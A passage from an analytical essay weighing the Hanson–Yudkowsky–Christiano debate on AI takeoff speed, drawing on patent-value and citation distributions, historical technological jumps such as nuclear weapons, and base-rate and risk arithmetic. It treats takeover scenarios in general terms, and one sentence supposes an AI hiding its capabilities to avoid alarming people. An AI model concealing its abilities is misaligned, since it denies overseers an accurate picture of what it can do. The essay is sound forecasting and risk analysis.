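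Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory on the past. If changes to the process of invention matter most, the largest speed-ups should coincide with events like the arrival of human culture, writing and science. But the speed-ups that came with humans, farming and industry were similar in size. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did not help farming much. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guesses that industry could not begin until there were networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

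Yudkowsky replied that farming hadn't crossed his mind as a major innovation. He was interested in how fast a process finds better designs, and output is a poor measure of that, since wolves that hunt better may only replace the old wolves. Farming mattered to him mostly because it meant a hundred times as many brains. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he hoped there was some other data to connect them to.

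Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about speed, because no one can predict from two or three past transitions how fast a machine that rewrites itself will improve. But Hanson noticed that this objection doesn't address inequality between first and later movers. If rivals also have self-improving machines, their growth will depart from past trends too. The objection supports the case for a local takeoff only if it is combined with an argument that automated research would favour the leader.

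### Christiano's test and current growth

Christiano predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year, so people can check whether change is gradual. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while a world economy that doubles every 25 years grows by less than 3 percent a year. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

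The United States has seen nothing like 19 percent, even though its spending on AI is very large. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He cautioned that without the investment boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that subtracting imported hardware also shrinks the contribution to growth.

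There is also little sign yet that AI has made the US economy more productive. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (2026) reports that US output per hour worked rose by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. But growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and equipment don't explain, was only 0.07 percent after adjusting for how hard firms used their workers and machines.

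These figures show that neither of Christiano's doublings has begun, so they don't count for or against him yet. Yudkowsky would also expect them, because he thinks AI may have little effect on output until very late. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work, and an AI that wanted to avoid alarming people could hide what it can do.

Hanson's own forecast would probably fail the test. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth. With the parameters in his paper and a starting growth rate like today's, the extra growth would more than quadruple each year. Output would rise by less than half in the four years before the first year in which it doubled. Output statistics would therefore give very little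 warning, even though thousands of firms might be sharing the gains.

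## How the value of innovations is distributed

Hanson's argument depends heavily on the claim that most of the value of innovation lies in many small improvements. In March 2018 he wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that a "vast literature" clearly supports this claim, but the literature is more divided. Economists who trace falling costs inside factories find that minor changes account for much or most of the savings, while those who estimate what patents are worth find that a small share of patents holds much of the value.

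Both findings can be true. Hanson's claim has a strong version, that small innovations are together worth more than large ones, and a weak version, that no single innovation or handful of them is worth a large part of the total. Hanson needs only the weak version to argue against a local takeoff. If ten thousand inventions out of a million hold most of the value, a project that makes one of them still has very little of the total value.

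### Savings inside factories

The evidence for the strong version is strongest in manufacturing. Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, used thirty years of cost records from several DuPont rayon plants to estimate how much each kind of change had saved. About 80 percent of the fall in unit costs came from minor technical changes. In 1963, Kenneth Knight similarly attributed performance gains in general-purpose computers to a great many small improvements by designers.

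In oil refining, value was split more evenly between original innovations and later improvements. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, followed nine new processes for cracking, which breaks heavy oil molecules into lighter ones for motor fuel. He divided each process into an alpha phase, which ends with the first commercial plant, and a beta phase, in which refiners build bigger units, borrow advances from other industries and learn to run the equipment better. He judged the later improvements to be as significant as the original innovations, whether measured by costs, resources saved or output. A later refining study, *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994), compared the present value of the two and found higher returns from the incremental changes.

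"As significant as" supports Hanson less than it may seem to. If the improvements produced about half the gains, the original innovation produced the other half in a single step, which is fairly lumpy. The French inventor Eugene Houdry introduced catalytic cracking in 1936, and the large oil companies that had no stake in his firm had to adopt his process or find another. A group led by Standard Oil of New Jersey developed a process that avoided his patents, but it went into commercial use six years after his. Six years would be a very long lead in AI.

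Neither Hollander nor Enos sampled inventions at random. Hollander's records come from plants that already made rayon, so they can't show how much the invention of rayon was worth. Enos studied only processes that succeeded.

### What patents are worth

Patent studies cover many more inventions, and they all find extreme inequality in value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight datasets on the returns to inventions from companies and universities. The top 10 percent of inventions accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of the returns across the datasets. Ariel Pakes had earlier estimated the value of European patents, and *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* gives his results by country. The top tenth of patents accounted for 69 percent of the value in France, 56 percent in Britain and 47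 percent in Germany. The bottom half accounted for between 2 and 7 percent.

The largest of these studies, *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017), uses share prices to estimate the value of 1.8 million patents that the United States granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. For each patent, Kogan and colleagues measured how the company's shares moved, relative to the market, over the three days starting when the patent was issued. They then estimated how much of the movement was due to the patent and multiplied that by the value of the company. In 1982 prices, the median estimate was $3.2 million and the mean was $10.4 million, while one patent in a hundred was worth more than $121 million. The reported percentiles imply that the most valuable tenth of patents held at least 37 percent of the total value, and the bottom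 half at most 9 percent.

These dollar figures partly measure the size of the companies. Kogan and colleagues estimate that only about 1.5 percent of the variation in returns over the three days reflects the patent, so their method heavily smooths the differences between patents. The estimated effect on the share price is only about ten times as large at the 99th percentile as at the first, but the dollar value is about 12,000 times as large. Most of the spread in dollar values must come from what the companies were worth and how many patents they received on the same day.

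Even so, the strong version of Hanson's claim looks wrong for patents in most of these datasets, unless much of the top tenth counts as "small". The weak version could still be true, because the top tenth of 1.8 million patents is 180,000, and even the top hundredth is 18,000.

### Why inequality need not produce a winner

A Pareto distribution, the standard model of very unequal quantities, shows when the weak version holds. If the least valuable innovation is worth m, the fraction of innovations worth more than x is (m/x)^α. When the exponent α is lower, large values become rare more slowly, so the distribution is more unequal.

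To find the share held by the top fraction p, start with the cut-off for belonging to it, which is m · p^(−1/α). If α is greater than 1, the innovations above any cut-off are worth on average α/(α−1) times the cut-off, and all innovations together are worth on average α/(α−1) times m. Dividing the value above the cut-off by the total gives

share of the top fraction p = p · p^(−1/α) = p^((α−1)/α)

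| α | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% |

The most valuable of n innovations is typically worth about m · n^(1/α), because only about one in n should exceed that value. If the average value is finite, the total grows in proportion to n, so the largest innovation's share falls roughly as n^(1/α − 1). With α at 1.5, the largest of a thousand innovations typically accounts for between 4 and 5 percent of the total value, and the largest of a million accounts for about 0.4 percent. The top 1 percent accounts for about 22 percent in both cases, because it grows from 10 innovations to 10,000.

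This reassurance weakens as α approaches 1. At 1.1, a thousandfold increase in the number of innovations cuts the largest one's share by a factor of only two or three. At exactly 1, the largest share shrinks only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of innovations grows. Below 1, the reassurance disappears because the distribution has no finite average. Larger samples keep including innovations so valuable that the total grows only as fast as the largest of them. With α at 0.7, the total averages about 3.3 times the largest innovation's value, however many innovations there are, so one lucky project could hold roughly a third of the total value.

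Real data lie close to this boundary. If the returns in Scherer and Harhoff's eight datasets followed a Pareto distribution throughout, a 48 percent share for the top tenth would imply an α of about 1.5, and a 93 percent share an α of about 1.03. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) estimated α directly from the most valuable inventions. They found values between 3 and 5 for patent citations but only about 0.7 for financial returns, and warned that the average return might not exist.

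Reaction Wheel's *One Process* (2020), a blog essay arguing that there is no real divide between incremental and radical innovation, ranks productivity improvements in container-glass production by size. The second is roughly half as large as the first, the third roughly a third as large, and so on, which corresponds to the borderline case of α = 1. Under that exact pattern, the largest of ten improvements makes up 34 percent of the total, the largest of a thousand 13 percent, and the largest of a million 7 percent.

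There are reasons to doubt the figure of 0.7. An invention can't be worth more than the whole economy, so the true average must be finite, although that ceiling is too high to reassure anyone worried about a takeoff. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel also found, in an earlier survey of German patent holders, that a lognormal curve fitted the most valuable patents better than a Pareto. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, and the largest item's share of the total always shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. It is hard to tell the two curves apart because there are few very valuable inventions to study, and the dispute about takeoff depends on how those inventions are distributed.

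Even when α is fairly high, the largest innovation is a small share of the total only if n is large. A project stays ahead only until others match its advance, so its innovation should be compared with what everyone else achieves in the meantime. With α at 1.5, the largest of ten innovations typically makes up about a quarter of their combined value. If a field produces only ten important advances before rivals catch up, the project with the largest one could be well ahead for a while. Hanson's argument from the whole history of invention is strongest when copying is slow enough for many other innovations to arrive, but slow copying also gives the leader more time to use its own. A large n supports his argument most when the other advances arrive quickly and the leader's rivals can share them.

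### The citation test

Hanson relies on a different kind of evidence, citation counts, when he says AI research is no lumpier than other research. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The resulting distributions for 14 fields, from mathematics to tropical medicine, nearly coincided and were close to a single lognormal, with a variance of 1.3 in the logarithm of the rescaled count.

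On that curve, the top 10 percent of papers receive about 44 percent of citations and the top 1 percent about 12 percent. The most cited paper in each field and year that Radicchi and colleagues list received between 0.4 and 4.6 percent of the citations, and the highest share was in a group of only 444 papers. Hanson made the same point to AI Impacts in 2019, saying that the few most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations.

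In his March 2018 post, Hanson proposed using this regularity as a test that people could run at once. Yudkowsky had cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view and had asked what, short of the world ending, would change his mind. Hanson answered that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should hardly alter anyone's estimate of the overall distribution, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. For his test, he reasoned that larger advances should attract more citations, so if machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal. He expected that they would not be.

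The baseline is less uniform than Hanson supposed. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the comparison for 184 fields, using about 750,000 papers from 1999 and ten years of citations. They rescaled the citation counts, found the score that marks the top tenth of all papers, and calculated what share of each field's papers passed it. If every field had the same curve, about 13 fields should have fallen outside 9 to 11 percent by chance, but 55 did. The extremes were crystallography, at 7 percent, and paper and wood materials, at 14 percent. Fields that were high or low in 1994 tended to be so again in 1999, so chance explains only part of the variation. Excluding uncited papers, as Radicchi and colleagues had done, removed most of the discrepancy.

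Waltman and colleagues also found that fields differ much more when one counts only three years of citations. This complicates a test of recent machine learning, because new papers have had little time to be cited. A fair test would count citations over the same short period in the comparison fields, and would call machine learning unusual only if it fell outside the normal spread among fields.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the test on machine-learning papers from the deep-learning period. The closest match in Radicchi and colleagues' data is a set of 704 papers from 1999 in the category "Computer Science, Cybernetics". Their citation curve has the common variance of 1.3, and the top paper received 1.7 percent of the citations. This agrees with Hanson's expectation, but the papers are much too old to settle whether it holds for deep learning.

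A few days after publishing the proposal, Hanson added the caveat that a paper's citations might depend on its rank within its field rather than on the size of its advance. If researchers always cited the best paper most and the second best somewhat less, no matter how much better the best was, every field would have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields before believing it.

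The caveat seems more damaging than he allowed. Highly cited papers tend to attract more citations, as a passage he quoted in the same post explains. Radicchi and colleagues also mention that the votes candidates receive in proportional elections follow nearly the same lognormal curve, with a variance of about 1.1, but this is no reason to think that candidates and scientific discoveries vary equally in quality. The shared curve may reflect how people distribute their attention. If so, an ordinary result for machine learning would be weak evidence about the size of its advances, though a very unusual result would still be interesting.

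Hanson also asked whether patents in computer science and machine learning are more unequal in value than patents in other fields. Unlike ranks, monetary values can be used to measure how much better one invention is than another. However, the patents that Kogan and colleagues studied end in 2010, before most of the growth of deep learning.

### Money, citations and capability

A local takeoff concerns what a system can do, and neither patent citations nor patent value measures that directly. Kogan and colleagues define a patent's value as the present value of the monopoly profits it brings its owner, so a minor advance that keeps competitors out can be worth a great deal. In 2001 IBM patented a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane toilet. Other patents cited it 21 times, which put it in the top fifth for its year, but IBM stopped paying the renewal fee. IESE Business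 School describes the opposite case, a Coca-Cola patent for carbonating drinks on demand. It received four citations in a decade but ranked in the top 1 percent of its technological class for economic value. Coca-Cola already had the brand and the distribution to profit from it.

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018) tried to identify important inventions from the text of patents, without relying on money or citations. They compared patents from 1840 to 2010 and counted a patent as significant if its text differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. They treated the most significant patents as breakthroughs. Their measure predicts future citations and correlates strongly with market value. But IESE Business School reports that patents with the power to transform an industry often bring in little money at first. For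 example, a small company called Healthetech filed one for wearable monitors in 2000, years before the technology caught on.

This makes the figure of 0.7 for financial returns less alarming. Some of the inequality in returns comes from brands, distribution and legal monopolies, so the underlying technology is probably less lumpy than the returns are. Others built on Healthetech's idea, which also supports Hanson's view of spillover. But an AI developer could use an advance in its own research without first finding customers for it.

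Both kinds of record also leave out innovations that nobody publishes or patents. Many are small adjustments on a factory floor, and leaving them out makes innovation look lumpier than it is. Others are trade secrets, and a project heading for a local takeoff would presumably keep its best idea secret. Hollander's cost records, which are the evidence that most favours Hanson, avoid this problem within the plants they cover. They also come closer to measuring capability, since a plant that makes the same fibre for less has become better at making it.

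### When small improvements depend on large ones

Adding up the value of innovations treats them as independent, but many small ones would be impossible without a large one. The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes macroinventions, which are radical ideas without clear precedent, from the microinventions that refine and adapt them. He credits microinventions with most productivity gains, but thinks their returns diminish unless new macroinventions come along. On this view, Hollander's 80 percent correctly describes where the savings arose, but is a poor guide to what would have happened if rayon had not been invented.

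*One Process* models this dependence as a simple tree in which each technology supports those above it, so an improvement near the root also improves everything built on it. A tree with four levels and three branches at each step has 40 technologies. Improving the root affects all 40, while improving one of the 27 at the top affects only that technology. If every technology improves once, the root accounts for about 28 percent of the total effect and the whole top level for 19 percent. With more levels, the root's share falls to roughly one divided by the number of levels, but the root is still far more important than any other single technology.

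The model assumes that gains pass up the tree automatically. Reaction Wheel concedes that this is untrue. A better way of printing circuits makes better microprocessors possible, but somebody has to design them, and much of that work is innovation too. Hanson had made a similar point about Engelbart's tools, and he told AI Impacts that the need for many small matching insights smooths the overall pace of progress.

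The economist Martin Weitzman's theory of recombinant growth explains why so much work follows a new idea. It models innovation as combining existing ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs, and one more idea adds another hundred. The possibilities soon outnumber what anyone can test, so progress comes to depend on how much effort people can put into testing them. A project that kept its idea secret would have the hundred new pairs to itself, but it would have to explore them with its own staff and computers. If it published the idea, people everywhere would explore them faster and share the results.

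A large innovation can be essential without giving its owner a decisive lead. To gain that lead, the owner must also develop the small improvements that make the innovation useful before others learn the main idea. Hanson's case is strong when developing those improvements takes many people and a long time, but it would be much weaker if AI systems inside one project could do that work.

Another objection is that a local takeoff could happen even if every innovation is small. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page of notes on Hanson's use of the word, raises the possibility that ordinary lumpiness is already enough, since power laws are lumpy anyway. It also describes a system that hardly improves until the last of many small insights is in place, as Hanson himself expects of brain emulation. A commenter on Hanson's 2018 post made the same point about the first nuclear bomb, since many of the improvements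 behind it added nothing to the explosive yield until someone combined them. The individual insights in such a project need not be especially valuable or well cited, so patent values and citations would not show that a jump was coming.

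## How often technology jumps ahead of its trend

Finding out how often a technology's performance jumps ahead of its trend requires data on its performance over time, not patent values or citation counts.

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts compiled records for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis, for *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020. For each new value in a record, they extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years early the value had arrived. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have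 taken over 130 years at the old pace.

The group called a jump large if it put a technology at least a hundred years ahead of its trend, and robust if they judged that the new value clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the trend. They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but only 14 were both large and robust. These occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and were caused by ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin.

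### What the jumps have in common

Many of the jumps were in qualities that few people were trying hard to maximise. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, because the German army built it mainly to frighten Parisians. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 trends had 0.7.

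Six of the trends measured something close to a product's main purpose. AI Impacts counted only two jumps in these trends, each worth less than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The count seems to leave out two apparent jumps in cotton ginning, but those jumps may come from gaps in the eighteenth-century data. Six trends are not many, but the pattern is what Hanson would expect, since people who pay for a product's main purpose also pay for small improvements to it.

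Some famous inventions caused little or no visible jump in the relevant trend. Penicillin caused none in American syphilis deaths. After the printing press arrived, book output began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, but Grace found no clear jump at the start.

Jumps and faster growth often came together, though. Fifteen trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.4 kelvin a year before the new ceramic and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. If this pattern is real, a project that jumps ahead may also start to progress faster, and its rivals may do the same as soon as they learn what it did.

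### Why the count is uncertain

Grace and her colleagues chose trends that they thought might contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the growth of those ships was closer to a hyperbola, and measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

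Measuring jumps in years is a more serious problem for AI, because a few years can transform a fast-moving technology, while a century may bring only modest improvement in a slow one. A commenter under Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret American AI project costing a trillion dollars at a time when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Spending on computation was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold leap would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. The commenter found this reassuring, since AI Impacts would not count so small a jump. It seems more like a defect in the measure, because a four-year lead in AI could be enormous. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in an image-recognition contest, had no ten-year jumps, but that is only weak evidence against jumps big enough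 to matter in a takeoff.

Another commenter objected to looking for continuity in hindsight, because with enough digging someone can usually find a measure that rose smoothly, even if few people were watching it at the time. He asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. It is the subject of a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200.

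These objections are strong when the question is whether outsiders will get a useful warning. They are weaker against Hanson, who asks whether one project will leave all the others behind. The Aztecs, for example, faced a sudden change even though several European countries had large ships.

### Nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky's supporters have a much better example in the atomic bomb. An explosive can be rated by how many kilograms of TNT it would take to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from a rating of 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, rated about 4,500, which is about 11 more doublings. At the old rate of doubling, the bomb arrived more than five thousand years early. AI Impacts estimates about seven thousand years. If the old trend had been linear, the bomb would have been about three million years early.

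The leap in yield followed years of work that produced no nuclear explosion. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and its engineers had to scale up the production of uranium and plutonium from almost nothing. The post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* calls it a mistake to attribute the bomb's suddenness entirely to the physics of the chain reaction. A commenter replied that people who make such claims pick the time window and the metric to fit their story. He has a point, since the years of preparation did not make the effect on Hiroshima any less sudden. But the preparation limited who could have built the bomb. A local takeoff requires a project that starts small, which rules out one that needs new industrial plants and tens of billions of dollars.

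Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper either, although AI Impacts describes its evidence on cost as weak. The United States also lost its monopoly after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A jump equal to seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate therefore did not produce a long lead. The comparison is less reassuring if an AI can help to design its successor, because four years would then be a very long time.

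Grace lists four features that may explain the atomic bomb's jump. The bomb used a new source of energy, its funding rose sharply, it was already worth a huge effort by the time physicists understood that it was possible, and its mechanism involves a threshold. Two of these fit AI badly, because developers already spend so much that a sudden rise on the same scale would be difficult, and people have been discussing human-level AI for decades. It is much harder to say whether AI will involve a threshold or anything like a new source of energy.

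### Products that need every part

Most technologies still work to some degree when parts are missing. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses guns as an example. Early guns were worse than crossbows in some ways and better in others, and gunsmiths improved them over centuries. By contrast, a fission bomb is of little use until every necessary part works, and the same is true of Hanson's brain emulations.

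A chain reaction, which Yudkowsky compared to self-improvement, can have a very sharp threshold. While k (further fissions per fission) is below one, a single fission leads to

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions in all. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Above one, the expected number keeps growing until the fuel runs out or flies apart. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that reactors with k at 0.999 and at 1.001 behave completely differently, though their designs are almost the same. The formula also implies some warning, because output rises before k reaches one. But if k rises at a steady pace, nearly all of that warning comes at the very end.

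A technology can also jump ahead on one measure because it first had to reach a threshold on another. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aircraft could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Sixteen years of gradual improvement therefore appeared all at once in the record for Atlantic crossing speeds. Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Grace notes that someone who had been following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

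Capable AI could have a threshold of this kind in reliability. Suppose a task has a hundred steps and an error at any of them ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the task 37 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes it 90 percent of the time. A small gain in accuracy on single steps would then greatly affect whether people could leave the system to work alone. People can make the threshold less sharp by checking the work and correcting errors, so the less reliable system is still worth paying for.

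That is the main reason to doubt that AI resembles a bomb. In 2021 Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve in small steps, and greatly speed up programming long before any takeoff. Companies have since sold many generations of such assistants. Yudkowsky doesn't think this settles the matter, because he expects a deeper kind of general reasoning that present methods may not yet have reached, and useful products could appear before that threshold.

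Even if there is a threshold, rivals may be close to it. A team with 19 of 20 necessary parts gets no results from them, but it is only one part behind a competitor that has all 20. The leader then keeps its advantage only if the last part is hard to find or copy, or if crossing the threshold speeds up its own work so much that a short lead is enough.

### Crowded fields

The essay on discontinuous progress gives neglect as a second cause of jumps. When few people work on a problem, one team can make several breakthroughs before anyone else tries. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in September 2021.

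Christiano relied on the generalisations that valuable things usually take a lot of work to make, and that more people work on something the more valuable it would be. When many well-funded teams have been searching for years, they have probably already found the easy gains, so one team is unlikely to find a single idea that puts it far ahead. He concluded that if some system could take off in a day, somebody would have had one years earlier that could take off in a month, and the earlier system would have taken off first.

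Yudkowsky answered with cases in which small teams succeeded at something nobody else had managed. The Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly under control, rather than one with four times the wingspan of a plane that had failed. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also said that Apple, which could offer almost any salary, had failed to find a successor 90 percent as good as Steve Jobs. He based this on his memory of a conversation. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that Apple's share price looked very healthy.

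The Wright brothers fit Christiano's account quite well. Their most important predecessor was the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, whose death prompted them to start working on flight. According to The Roots of Progress, they spent years working on control with gliders before they added a motor. They had few competitors, partly because a machine that could fly a few hundred feet had little commercial value. Aircraft became important only after many more improvements, and by then many companies were building them. In Yudkowsky's summary of this position, there could be a secret only because the industry was tiny and the invention was almost worthless at first.

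Amazon and Bitcoin are harder to classify. Market value is a poor measure of technical progress, so these examples do not show that anyone's technology leapt ahead. Buyers prefer the marketplace with the most sellers, and people prefer the currency that others accept, so a slightly better or earlier product can take most of a market. This suggests that a small technical lead can become a large commercial one, which is a problem for Hanson even if progress is smooth.

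Another difficulty is deciding how broadly to define the field that has to be crowded. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes in 1900, but balloons and airships had attracted much effort. Anyone who draws the boundary after seeing who won can attribute every surprise to a neglected field. Yudkowsky raised this problem against Christiano, arguing that the decisive system might belong to a crowded class of technology but sit in an unusual part of it, where one developer invests $1 billion before anyone else has invested $100 million. Christiano replied that if this were likely, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear suddenly. Yudkowsky thought regulation and institutional inertia would usually prevent that.

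Far more people work on AI now than in 2008 or 2021, so Christiano's argument against neglected gains has become stronger. But they mostly work on similar methods. Their failure to find a large shortcut is good evidence that those methods contain none, and weaker evidence about designs that few people have tried.

### The base rate and the risk

Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. He judged, mostly from reading Wikipedia, that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those, or 4 of the 50 technologies, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey offered a partial check, reporting that the group had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly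 made big jumps and had found large, robust jumps in three.

About one technology in ten seems to make a large, clear jump at some point. Sempere's figures imply a chance of roughly 0.1 percent a year for a technology picked at random, and AI Impacts' average is the same. This yearly figure is probably too low for AI because it averages over long periods in which little happened. In AI Impacts' data, about 14 percent of all progress came in large, robust jumps. That share is a better guide to a period in which AI improves enormously within a few years, though it is probably too high because of how the group chose its trends.

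Forecasters have adjusted these numbers in opposite directions. Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large jump in AI at any time to 30 percent, though he admitted he had no principled method for this. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah started from about 5 percent and argued for less, because the field is old and busy and the jump would have to come at one particular point, near human-level ability. A 1 to 10 percent chance of a jump at that point seems reasonable. The chance of a jump that also produces a local takeoff must be lower, because the leader would still have to stay ahead of its imitators.

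Rob Bensinger of MIRI thinks such base rates are nearly useless here. He argued that someone in 1800 who learned that new physics would make city-destroying bombs possible could not have estimated their power from the history of ships and buildings. He compared relying on the base rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books, and argued that humans have already taken over the world once through general intelligence. Shah replied that he saw nothing in AI that corresponded to new physics. The bookshop comparison works only if human-level AI is different in kind from earlier systems, which depends on what intelligence consists of.

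A small probability can still account for most of the danger. AI Impacts argues that a large jump would be more likely to take people by surprise and to shift power abruptly. Let p be the probability of a jump, and suppose that catastrophe is r times as likely after a jump as without one. The jump then contributes more than half of the total risk whenever

r > (1 − p)/p

If the probability of a jump, p, is 5 percent, jumps contribute more to the total risk of catastrophe than gradual transitions do only if r, the risk with a jump divided by the risk without one, exceeds 19. In 2008 Hanson gave 1 percent as his upper limit for the probability of a sudden rise to overwhelming power, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate would exceed 10 percent. The ratio has to exceed 99 if p is 1 percent and 9 if p is 10 percent. Suppose p is 5 percent and half of all jumps would end in catastrophe. Jumps would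 then contribute more to the total if the risk without one were below about 2.6 percent. If a gradual transition carried a 10 percent risk, it would contribute more than jumps even if every jump were fatal.

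## Whether intelligence comes from a few principles or many parts

The chance of a sudden jump in AI capability depends partly on what intelligence is made of. Hanson thinks of it as a large collection of useful parts, so no single improvement would make all of it better. Yudkowsky thinks it comes mostly from a few deep principles, some of them still undiscovered. If he is right, a small team that discovers one could improve nearly everything its AI does.

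Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that most of the value of tools lies in the more specific ones, and that he expects the same of intelligence. He argued that academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence, but living things and industries improve through many small changes. At the 2011 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he again compared minds to cities. He asked the audience to imagine a new city in the desert that avoided all of New York's mistakes about where to put roads, subways and pipes. He predicted that few people would move there, because a city is good mainly when many people are already there doing many specific things. He thinks a good mind likewise owes most of its power to the knowledge, routines and strategies it has built up.

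Yudkowsky argued from the size of the human genome that the brain is not very complicated compared with, say, the operating system Windows Vista. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, and he thought at least 90 percent of that was junk. After reading surveys of cognitive science, he guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. When Hanson said that an AI in a basement would need a series of architectural breakthroughs to overtake the world, Yudkowsky answered that it might need only one or two.

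The DNA argument limits how long the recipe for a brain can be, but it is weak evidence of how many ideas the recipe contains. Seventy-five megabytes is roughly the text of a hundred novels, which leaves room for many small adjustments. A short recipe can also produce a brain that has to learn most of what makes it useful.

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not always mean the same thing by "content" and "architecture". Hanson said that if a better mind owed its power to a million little pieces, he would call most of them content, though Yudkowsky might call them architecture. The chance of a takeoff depends less on the label than on how many separate things a project has to get right.

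### The 2011 lists

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the debate, Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful undiscovered insights and replied to each. He then added five reasons of his own for thinking such insights are rare. The lists cover individual minds, the history of the species and AI research.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests that something general underlies them. Hanson answered that abilities might go together because clever people marry each other, because one ability makes another more useful, or because brain chemistry affects the whole brain. In 2014 he added that even independent parts would produce the pattern, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the parts of a mind vary in quality independently, each task uses a random 40 percent of them, and a person's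 score is the total quality of the parts used. Any two tasks then share about 40 percent of their parts, so scores on them correlate at about 0.4.

Yudkowsky also thinks people reason so badly that there must be much better designs for a mind. His example was a puzzle about cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number has a vowel on its back. The answer is the even numbers and the consonants, and many people get this wrong. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that it isn't clear such mistakes hurt people much in real decisions. Cheaper computing would allow more accuracy without any new insight.

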